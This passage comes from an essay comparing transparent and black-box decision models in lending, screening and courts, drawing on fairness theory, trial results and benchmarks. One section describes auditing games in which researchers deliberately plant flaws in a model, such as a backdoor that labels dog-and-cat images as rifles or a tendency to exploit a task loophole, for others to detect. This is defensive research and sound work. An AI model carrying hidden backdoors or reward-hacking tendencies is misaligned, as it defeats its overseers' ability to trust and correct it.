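*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that simplifying a rule can itself harm a disadvantaged group, although many people expect simple rules to be fairer because unfairness is easier to see in them.

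In their model, each applicant has a true score f, such as the chance of repaying a loan. The score depends on the applicant's features, x, and not on whether the applicant belongs to the advantaged group A or the disadvantaged group D. Group D is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have good features. Formally, whenever f(x) > f(x′),

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

where μ(x, A) is the share of the population that belongs to group A and has features x. In other words, the ratio of A to D rises at every step up in the true score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also rule out coincidental ties between averages.

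A simple rule, such as a short decision tree, sorts applicants into cells, each defined by the values of only some features. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, the average of their true scores, and in at least one cell those true scores differ. The lender then accepts applicants from the highest-scoring cell down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge the result by its efficiency, the average true score of the people accepted, and its equity, the share of them who come from group D.

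They prove two results:

- **Every simple rule can be improved.** Some other rule is at least as efficient and as equitable at every acceptance rate, and strictly better on both measures at one rate or more.
- **Simplifying creates a reason to discriminate.** If a rule ignores group membership and mixes people with different true scores, adding group membership to it raises efficiency and lowers equity.

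A made-up lender shows how this works. It has 2,000 applicants, half from each group, and enough money for 550 loans.

| Applicant has | Group A | Group D | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job and savings | 450 | 100 | 90% |
| Steady job only | 350 | 200 | 50% |
| Savings only | 100 | 200 | 30% |
| Neither | 100 | 500 | 10% |

Suppose the lender uses a simple rule and asks only whether applicants have steady jobs. It can't distinguish between the 1,100 who do, so it picks 550 of them at random. The next table compares the expected results with those of three other rules.

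| Rule | Loans repaid | Loans to group D |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job only | 385 | 150 |
| Steady job, but group D applicants who also have savings go first | 396 | 190 |
| Steady job, but group A goes first | 399 | 0 |
| Steady job and savings | 495 | 100 |

The second row illustrates the first theorem. The 100 people in group D with both a job and savings are excellent risks, but the simple rule does not identify them as such. Moving them to the front of the queue improves both columns.

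The third row illustrates the other theorem. Among applicants with steady jobs, 72.5% of group A and 63.3% of group D would repay, because more of group A also have savings. A lender that cares only about repayment therefore gains by favouring group A. If it also asked about savings, knowing an applicant's group would not improve its predictions.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a real-world counterpart in "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. They cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr in which racial gaps in callbacks widened after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records used race as a stand-in for them.

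Defenders of transparent models can object that the better rule in the second row uses group membership, which a lender may not be allowed to do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that in many settings the group is something admissions officers already consider, such as a poor neighbourhood or a weak school. Defenders have a stronger objection in the last row, where the most accurate rule gives fewer loans to group D than the simple rule does. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that this can happen in their own two-variable example. Replacing a short rule with an accurate black box could therefore reduce equity at some acceptance rates.

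The theorem also depends on a strong form of disadvantage. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where group D has a lower average score (0.174 versus 0.182) but is over-represented among the very best applicants. In that case, a simple rule can't be improved on both measures at once, and adding group membership helps group D.

The theorems also don't apply neatly to the choice between transparent models and black boxes. They don't cover linear models, which can give every applicant a different score, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave that extension open. A general version covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives a mixed set of people their average score. That includes k-means clusters with one repayment rate each, and also a neural network that gives the same well-calibrated score to people whose true chances differ, perhaps because the lender never recorded their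 savings. The harm comes from discarding information, and an EBM that uses both the job and the savings would avoid it while remaining readable. The argument counts against very short rules and against a regulator that forces lenders to use them.

### Images and free text

For some inputs, no known short formula works. A mammogram has millions of pixels, and the brightness of any one pixel means almost nothing. A regression could give each pixel a weight, but the same spot in the breast would fall on a different pixel if the woman stood slightly differently. Letters from benefit claimants pose a similar problem, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a page. Neural networks handle both by learning their own intermediate features, which is also why people can't follow them.

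Rudin's partial answer for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. For letters, a welfare office could have a language model pull out the dates and amounts, an official check them against the letter, and a readable formula make the decision. The black box would do only work that a person can verify, much like the outlining of organs that Rudin accepts. This approach fails when the decision depends on an overall impression that nobody can break down into facts, as may be true of a faint shadow on a scan.

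### Relying on tools that look inside

People who accept unreadable models disagree about what should replace reading them. Some trust tools that examine the model itself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of faults. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which he published in 2025, explains that researchers would scan a model, treat what they found, and scan it again.

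Amodei's example of the problem with opacity is mortgage lending, where he says the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions and therefore blocks the use of models that nobody can see inside. He adds that financial firms avoid such models in high-stakes work because they can't set limits on the errors, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Rudin could agree with this much, but Amodei's remedy is to make the powerful models inspectable rather than use simpler ones.

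Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features, or concepts a person can recognise, in one medium-sized language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a method that looks for combinations of a network's internal units that correspond to such concepts. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more features, so the researchers had mapped perhaps 3% at most. Even so, Anthropic's goal was for its methods to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

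This position needs evidence that the tools find real faults, and one way to test them is to plant faults deliberately. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another writer's interpretation of what the researcher Chris Olah believes, describes an "auditing game" that does this. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hopes that tools which reliably expose planted faults would also catch faults nobody planted. Developers could then discard a bad model before release and try again.

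Amodei describes a larger exercise of this kind at Anthropic. A red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The auditing game is well suited to verifying a debugging tool because the organisers know the correct answer. Estimating a detection rate takes many rounds, so one exercise in which several teams found one flaw isn't enough. Measuring false alarms requires some models with no planted fault. The planted flaws must also resemble those that matter in use. A tool that finds the rifle label might still overlook a bank's habit of recording late payments as missed, because there the network has correctly learned what was in its data.

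Even a tool that found every fault in a model would not give a refused applicant reasons they could contest, unless it could also explain that one decision. Amodei himself thinks it is too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. This supports funding the research, but it gives a lender little justification for using an unreadable model now.

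### Relying on measured results

Others care less about seeing inside the model. London argues that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, whereas structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they understand the forces almost completely. As Hatherley and colleagues recount, London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Both drugs still helped patients, and doctors knew this from experience.

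London adds that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to help people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a trial early after those taking the supplements got cancer and died at higher rates than those who weren't. London therefore wants models to pass careful tests of accuracy, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless firm evidence shows that simpler models benefit patients in some other way.

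In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation tools are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. They recommend thoroughly validating models, both where the developers built them and elsewhere, as a more direct route to those goals, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use. Babic and colleagues think explanations can do harm. In remarks quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they warn of "ersatz understanding", the false impression that one understands a black box better after reading an explanation of it.

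This view is closer to Rudin's than it looks, because she also distrusts explanations that a second model produces. She would remove the black box, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues would keep it and test it more rigorously.

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that patients care about their health, which an accurate model improves only if doctors use its output well. Some doctors may refuse to use a system they can't understand, which would waste its accuracy. Others may be right to prefer a slightly less accurate model if they can tell when to overrule it. In such cases, preferring the more accurate black box could lead to more patient deaths.

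Recent evidence supports their premise that doctors can be less accurate than the model they use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The trial doesn't show that a readable model would have helped the doctors more, and London could reply that it shows doctors do worse when they ignore an accurate system.

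### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest support for the outcome-based view comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software was Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network, a type of black-box model used for images. It sent mammograms with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, and it gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

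According to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

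The ratio of those rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided before the trial that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it passed. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a decrease. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result.

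The trial's results are a better reason to use the network in Swedish screening than any explanation of its workings would be. But the trial tested the network alongside radiologists, at least one of whom looked at every scan, so it doesn't show how the network would do alone. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

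### What an average leaves out

A woman whose cancer the screening missed can't find out why from a rate of 1.55 per 1,000. The network may have given her scan a low score because of the scanner, her anatomy or something no radiologist would consider relevant, and the trial doesn't show which. It also doesn't show why the radiologists in the comparison group missed a particular cancer.

A trial can also miss harm to a small group. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in detection was consistent across ages and breast densities. But the rates imply only about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. A minority that makes up 5% of the women would probably have four or five in each half of the trial. Even if AI support doubled that minority's rate of interval cancers, the researchers might not notice.

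Conditions also change after a trial. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and found no systematic differences between demographic groups. When the researchers ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, without affecting care, they had to reset its threshold because the scans differed from the earlier ones. Sánchez describes a worse case, in which hospitals were already using a sepsis model and its users had not noticed that it performed poorly. When outsiders tested the model, it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

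A defender of measured results can reply that more measurement exposed both problems, and that nobody would have seen them by reading a formula. That seems right, and it means one trial is not enough, so the hospital has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes for as long as it uses the model.

Such monitoring is possible in breast screening because a biopsy or later diagnosis usually shows whether the patient had cancer. It is harder for lenders and courts. A bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and Kleinberg and colleagues could not see what jailed defendants would have done if released. A court could still test the score by giving it to judges in randomly chosen cases, then comparing the total numbers of people jailed and court dates missed with and without it. This would show whether the score helps overall, but not which people were jailed because of a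 wrong prediction. Those people have the most reason to ask how the model works.

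## How much accuracy a transparent model gives up

Rudin thinks making a model readable usually doesn't reduce its accuracy, and her opponents think it can. Any loss depends on the task and on whether the transparent model fits straight lines, like a linear regression, or curves, like an explainable boosting machine (EBM). In most of the comparisons below, accuracy improves more from the linear model to the EBM than from the EBM to boosted trees.

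### Why a good simple model may exist

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the idea into an argument about simple models. They define the Rashomon set as

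R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ }

Here F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f\* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. If the best tree gets 18% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that gets at most 19% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the set.

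Now suppose that the simple models are a small part of a large, complicated class. If good models are common in the large class, some of the simple ones are probably good too. In the easiest case to calculate, the simple models are a random sample of the large class. With a Rashomon ratio of 1% and 500 simple models, the chance that none of them is good is about

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

So a good simple model almost certainly exists, and the analyst knows this before looking for it.

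Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, so they also prove a version that replaces the sampling assumption with two conditions. Every good complicated model must have a simple model within some distance δ, and the loss must change by at most K for each unit of distance. A simple model within δ of the best complicated one then has a loss at most Kδ higher. There are at least as many good simple models as points that can fit into the Rashomon set more than 2δ apart, so the guaranteed number depends on the size of the set.

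The argument fails if the simple models are all clustered in one part of the large class, far from the good ones, or if a small change to a model can sharply increase its loss. The theorem therefore depends mostly on the assumption that simple models come close to the good complicated ones, which is itself close to the theorem's conclusion.

 Most of these conditions are also hard to check on real data, as the three authors say themselves.

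*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review that Rudin co-wrote, repeats an earlier rule of thumb for deciding whether to search for a simple model. The analyst runs several standard methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set (the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) is probably large, and the search is worth the effort.

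### What noisy outcomes add

Whether someone will repay a loan depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness or a new job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this kind of randomness favours simple models. Their argument has four steps:

1. **Noise makes the loss more variable.** If a model is wrong with probability p, the variance of its loss is p(1 − p). Take a model with a 10% error rate and flip 20% of the outcomes at random. Its error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
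2. **Variable losses make training results less reliable.** The gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on new cases can be larger.
3. **The analyst notices and simplifies.** Tests on held-out cases show that complicated models do worse than they did in training, so the analyst picks a simpler class.
4. **Good models are more common in simpler classes.** Each extra level of depth in a decision tree creates bad trees faster than good ones.

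The experiments fit this account. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the trees that did best on held-out data were shallower. On 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they raised the maximum tree depth from one level to seven.

But the fourth step compares simple models only with the best simple model. The analyst still has to test whether that model can match the best complicated one. In the researchers' tests, noise also favoured boosted-tree models with fewer trees, but a sum of fewer trees may still be unreadable. The effect should also weaken as data accumulate, because the main term in their bound for the second step shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A bank with millions of loans can learn complicated patterns that a clinic with 500 patients can't. Semenova and colleagues note that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly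 on experiments rather than tight bounds.

The theory is a reason to look for a simple model, especially when outcomes are noisy and data is limited, but it can't be used to predict how much accuracy a particular lender or court would lose by using one.

### Transparent models against each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares transparent models with one another on 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, and 79 classification datasets, where it is one of two categories. It tests nine regression methods and seven classification methods, and some, such as the EBM, are used for both.

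For regression, the researchers used R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. EBMs ranked first. The next best were symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), a neural version of the additive model, and a regression on powers and products of the inputs. Plain linear regression ranked near the bottom. It did worst where the relationship was far from a straight line, and about as well as the others where a single input tracked the outcome closely.

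For classification, the researchers used the F1 score, which balances the share of flagged cases that are correct against the share of true cases that the model flags. The EBM scored slightly higher than the other methods, and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated, did badly. The scores of the rest, including logistic regression, overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. The researchers also couldn't predict which method would perform best on a dataset from its size, balance or other traits.

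Most decisions about people are classifications, so this result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use logistic regression. However, the comparison includes no black boxes, so the transparent classifiers could all be less accurate than a black box by a similar amount.

### Against boosted trees and foundation models

The strongest competitors to transparent models are now tabular foundation models. Developers train these neural networks in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. The user supplies past cases with their outcomes, and the network predicts new cases without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company Prior Labs, describes one with 220 million parameters. A lender who uses it gets no fitted formula, not even an unreadable one, because each prediction depends on both the network and the past cases.

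TabArena, a public benchmark, compares such models with older methods on 51 datasets. The datasets have between 748 and 150,000 rows and come from ten fields, including finance and healthcare, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). The benchmark scores predictions of yes-or-no outcomes by AUC and predictions of numerical outcomes by the typical size of the error.

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains the two summary figures. Elo, a rating borrowed from chess, reflects how often one method beats another: a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Improvability reflects by how much a method trails the best one on each dataset:

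improvability = (error − lowest error) / error

A method with an error of 0.125 on a dataset where the best method has 0.100 gets 20%. The benchmark then averages over datasets.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full leaderboard. The table below uses the tuned version of each older method and the standard version of TabPFN-3.5. CatBoost is a widely used form of boosted trees.

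| Model | Classification: Elo | Improvability | Regression: Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,845 | 9.2% | 2,144 | 2.8% |
| CatBoost | 1,391 | 19.2% | 1,497 | 10.3% |
| EBM | 1,268 | 22.7% | 1,105 | 16.9% |
| Linear model | 1,027 | 33.1% | 397 | 38.8% |

By these ratings, CatBoost would beat the EBM on about two classification datasets in three, and TabPFN-3.5 would beat the EBM on more than nine in ten. The margins are less dramatic than these win rates. On a task where TabPFN-3.5 reached an AUC of 0.85, CatBoost would score about 0.83, the EBM 0.82 and the linear model 0.80, based on their average improvabilities. This conversion is rough because it treats an average over many datasets as if it came from one.

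For regression, the linear model is much less accurate than all the others. A rule that allowed only linear regression would make an insurer's estimates of claim sizes much less accurate, for instance, and an EBM would recover much of the lost accuracy.

EBMs lose accuracy when an outcome depends on three or more inputs jointly. For example, debt might be dangerous only for applicants who also have irregular income and no savings. An EBM combines at most two inputs at a time, so it can only approximate this three-way pattern. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of additive models, but notes that they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

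The best black boxes have also improved quickly. *TabArena* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported an improvability of 8.3% for LightGBM, another form of boosted trees, when tuned and combined into an ensemble. On the leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, the figure is 17.1%. Part of the rise comes from comparing LightGBM with the best of a larger set of methods, but much of it reflects the new foundation models. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) ranked one of these, LimiX-2-1016, first in November 2026, followed by Kumo-Tabular. Much of the older evidence that transparent models match black boxes compares them with boosted trees, which are no longer the most accurate black boxes.

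### A heart-attack screen

The accuracy gap on a single task can differ from the average over 51 datasets. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a 2022 American telephone survey of 442,067 people, 5.7% of whom said they had had a heart attack. They trained ten models to identify those people from their other answers, and repeated this with five random splits of the data.

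Before looking at the results, the researchers decided that the EBM would count as no worse than another model if they could rule out a deficit of more than 0.005 in AUC. On their main set of 37 inputs, the average AUCs included:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8395 |

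The EBM passed the test against all nine alternatives. Logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind the best model, though the researchers didn't formally test it against the leaders. When the models used 15 inputs that people could report without having seen a doctor, the EBM had the highest average by a very small margin. It took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, compared with about 19 minutes for TabICL.

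The noise argument predicts this pattern, which held despite the large amount of data. But the study doesn't test the current leaders, because TabPFN v2 is several versions older than TabPFN-3.5 and processed samples of only 10,000 rows at a time. The models were also identifying people who had survived a heart attack and remembered the diagnosis, which is easier to check than a forecast of who will have one.

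### A lender's applications

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a much larger gap. The study used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. This means that, given a random defaulter and a random repayer, the network would rank the defaulter as riskier about 79 times in 100, and the regression about 73 times.

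The neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, but its approval rates were less equal across groups. Alcarva measured the disparate-impact ratio, which is a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by that of the others, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network, although neither model used sensitive attributes as inputs.

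Adjusting the training made outcomes more equal. Reweighing, which gives some past cases more influence than others, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model if a second model can guess people's group from its output, raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. A lender that kept the readable logistic regression for the sake of fairness, without adjusting it, would have had a less accurate and less equal model than the one trained with adversarial debiasing.

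However, the 0.058 gap is the accuracy lost by using a linear model, which is only one kind of transparent model. Alcarva compared logistic regression with boosted trees and a neural network but did not include an EBM, which can fit curves and interactions between a few pairs of inputs. An EBM might have closed most of the gap or very little of it.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complicated ones. If predictive power means the improvement in AUC over guessing, logistic regression achieved 99% of the best model's power in the heart study and 80% of the neural network's in the loan study.

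### Images and free text

All these figures come from tables in which each column has a clear meaning, so we can infer almost nothing from them about scans or letters. The theory is also less useful there. It requires every good model to have a simple model close to it, and this fails for images because no simple formula on raw pixels comes close to a good image classifier.

Some tables also contain photographs or free text. *MulTaBench*, a benchmark described in *TabPFN-3.5*, has 20 datasets with an image column and 20 with a text column. For models that can't read such columns directly, the organisers use a separate neural network to turn each image or text into a list of numbers, then compress the list to 30 numbers. A linear regression fitted to those 30 numbers would be opaque even if its weights were published, because no one could say what each number means. Its accuracy would therefore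 not be evidence about transparent models.

### How far to trust the comparisons

A comparison can favor either transparent models or black boxes if it uses a weak model for the other side. On TabArena's classification datasets, a tuned linear model rates 1,027 and an untuned random forest 1,000. A researcher who compared only those two could report that transparency doesn't reduce accuracy. A reader of the loan study might treat logistic regression as the only transparent option and conclude that transparency always reduces accuracy a lot. A fair comparison needs a tuned EBM and a current foundation model, and few published studies include both.

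Leakage, which occurs when an input reveals the outcome because it results from that outcome, can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of model does. Bin Tareaf and colleagues first trained their models with two further inputs, an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan. Every model then reached an AUC of about 0.89, as in earlier studies of this survey. Removing the two inputs lowered each model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models. The leak also made logistic regression look slightly closer to the best model, since all the models could rely on the same two inputs. The gap between them was 0.0022 with the leak and 0.0035 without it.

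A benchmark also holds the data constant, so it leaves out the data corrections that Rudin credits to readable models. Someone reading a model might notice leakage, which mattered far more here than the choice of model. Still, the heart researchers spotted the suspect inputs by thinking about the questionnaire before they fitted any model, and a team with a black box could do the same.

Most benchmarks split the data at random, whereas a lender trains on past applicants and predicts future ones. Some of BeyondArena's 142 datasets test models on later periods or new groups, such as an unfamiliar hospital. According to *TabPFN-3.5*, earlier foundation models fell behind well-tuned conventional models on such data. TabPFN-3.5 catches up on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned neural networks still lead on the later-period and new-group tests overall. Linear models also trail on these tests,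 and the leaderboard has no EBM. The heart study includes an EBM and tests a change of one year. Every model lost less than 0.002 in AUC when applied to the 2023 survey without retraining.

The choice of metric can hide differences as well. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so a model can have a high AUC and still give everyone a risk that is far too high. In the heart study, the researchers had trained the conventional models to treat the rare heart-attack cases as if they were as common as the rest. Those models' predicted risks were off by 23 to 29 percentage points on average, compared with one point for the foundation models. A simple correction brought every model within half a point. Errors like these would not affect a lender that only ranks applicants, but a lender that set interest rates from the uncorrected risks would overcharge nearly everyone.

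Average accuracy can also hide who the errors affect. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) studied the family of additive models that includes EBMs. They found that versions using only a few inputs can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. Equally accurate versions sometimes differed on how an input affects the outcome. A large Rashomon set therefore makes a readable model easier to find, but gives less reason to believe any one model's account of how inputs affect the outcome.

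### What a one-point gap costs

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year. Its readable model gets 15% of them wrong and its black box 14%:

100,000 × (0.15 − 0.14) = 1,000

The readable model therefore makes 1,000 more mistakes a year. Against these, the lender has to set the harm from faults that it would have found only by reading the model. Let p be the chance that the black box has such a fault, and h the number of people it would harm before anyone noticed. The readable model does less harm if

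p × h > 1,000

If a fault would harm 5,000 people, the readable model is the better choice only when p is more than 20%. At 10%, the expected harm is 500 people, and the lender should prefer the black box. At 30%, the expected harm is 1,500 people, and the lender should prefer the readable model.

Mistakes the black box makes about applicants are already part of the 14% if they appear in the test data, so including them in h would count the same harm twice. The lender should include in h only faults that the test misses, such as late payments that the bank's software recorded as missed in both the training and test data.

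The 1,000 is also a net figure. The black box might be right about 3,500 people whom the readable model gets wrong, and wrong about 2,500 whom the readable model gets right. The choice of model would then change the result for 6,000 people. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, so a court would have to weight them before adding them up. Wrongly jailing someone, for example, does more damage than wrongly refusing a small loan.

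A small lender may not be able to tell whether the gap exists. With 1,000 past cases to test on, an error rate of 15% has a margin of about two percentage points either way, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 1,000 extra mistakes are then a guess, while an applicant who wants to contest a refusal clearly benefits from being able to read the model.

With enough data, a lender can measure the gap in accuracy directly. Estimating p is much harder, since it depends on how often people who read a transparent model notice its faults and how often debugging tools would have found the same faults in the black box.

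## Whether people understand transparent models and catch their faults

The argument for transparent models depends on someone reading a lender's or hospital's model correctly and noticing what is wrong with it. Rudin's engineers in New York found mistakes this way. But even the weights in a two-input regression are easy to misread, and in some experiments people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its errors than people who couldn't.

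### Inputs that overlap

Suppose a bank charges a late fee for almost every missed payment, so most borrowers have the same number of each. For those borrowers, these three formulas always give the same score:

- 8 × missed payments
- 4 × missed payments + 4 × late fees
- 16 × missed payments − 8 × late fees

Someone reading the third formula would think that late fees make a borrower safer. The few borrowers whose two counts differ determine which of these formulas least squares produces, so a handful of people can change the weights completely.

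*Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the formula for the weights in a two-input regression, once the analyst has rescaled the inputs and the outcome to the same spread:

weight on input 1 = (r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two inputs with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Swapping r₁ and r₂ gives the weight on input 2. If r₁₂ is 0.95, the formula divides by 0.0975, which magnifies small differences about ten times. Two samples of 100 borrowers might look like this:

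| | Missed payments: correlation with default | Late fees: correlation with default | Weight on missed payments | Weight on late fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Sample B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.66 | −0.14 |

Chance alone easily produces differences this small between samples of 100. The two regressions make nearly the same predictions (correlated at 0.97), yet late fees count against an applicant in one and in the applicant's favour in the other. A bank that refitted its model every year could refuse the same people for different published reasons. Dropping one of the inputs would steady the weights while barely weakening the fit, since missed payments alone explain 25% of the variation in sample A and both inputs together explain 25.6%.

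### Inputs that only cancel noise

A weight can also be large and stable even when the input is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up the brain signal of interest and the patient's heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best formula subtracts the second reading from the first, so the weights are 1 and −1. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

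In the next example, two groups of recordings differ on the first sensor but not on the second. The first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the group, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. Statisticians call an input like the second sensor a suppressor variable, because it is unrelated to the outcome but cancels noise in an input that is related to it.

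Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a medical case. A disease may be linked to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. To put made-up numbers on it, suppose that healthy pressure is 100 plus half a point for every year of age, and that the disease adds 20 points. A good model would then be

score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

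A 40-year-old with a pressure of 140 scores 20 and has the disease, while an 80-year-old with the same pressure scores 0 and is healthy. A patient who saw the negative weight on age might wrongly conclude that the disease becomes rarer with age. A regulator might object to the use of age and order the hospital to remove age from the model, which could then no longer distinguish these two patients.

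*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common belief, which it attributes to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. That conclusion seems too strong for decisions about individuals. The 80-year-old can still use the formula to check the arithmetic and see what reading would have changed the result, although the formula alone doesn't show whether an input is related to the disease.

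To remedy this in linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose checking how each input varies with the model's output across the data. In the heartbeat example, the output is the pure brain signal. Only the first sensor's readings rise and fall with it, so the second sensor gets a corrected value of zero. But this check requires the data, or at least the correlations between inputs, and an applicant who receives a published formula has neither. The 2026 paper adds that the curves of additive models, which include EBMs, can mislead in the same way, as can many post-hoc explanations of black boxes.

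### Groups that depend on the units

With k-means, even the choice between thousands and hundreds can change someone's group. Suppose a lender has two groups, with centres at an income of $20,000 and a debt of $10,000, and at an income of $40,000 and a debt of $5,000. An applicant earns $29,000 and owes $7,000. The lender measures income in thousands and assigns the applicant to the nearer centre:

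| Debt measured in | Squared distance to first centre | Squared distance to second centre | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 9² + 3² = 90 | 11² + 2² = 125 | First |
| Hundreds | 9² + 30² = 981 | 11² + 20² = 521 | Second |

An applicant who owes $7,000 needs an income of $29,875 to join the second group if debt is measured in thousands, but $17,500 if it is measured in hundreds. The threshold changes because measuring debt in hundreds makes a dollar of debt count for ten times as much distance as a dollar of income.

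Analysts usually rescale every input to the same spread before running k-means, so that the result doesn't depend on the units. But the result does depend on who is in the sample, and the analyst has decided that a typical difference in debt matters exactly as much as a typical difference in income. An applicant could follow every step of the procedure and still not find a reason for that decision.

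### What it costs to explain the groups with a tree

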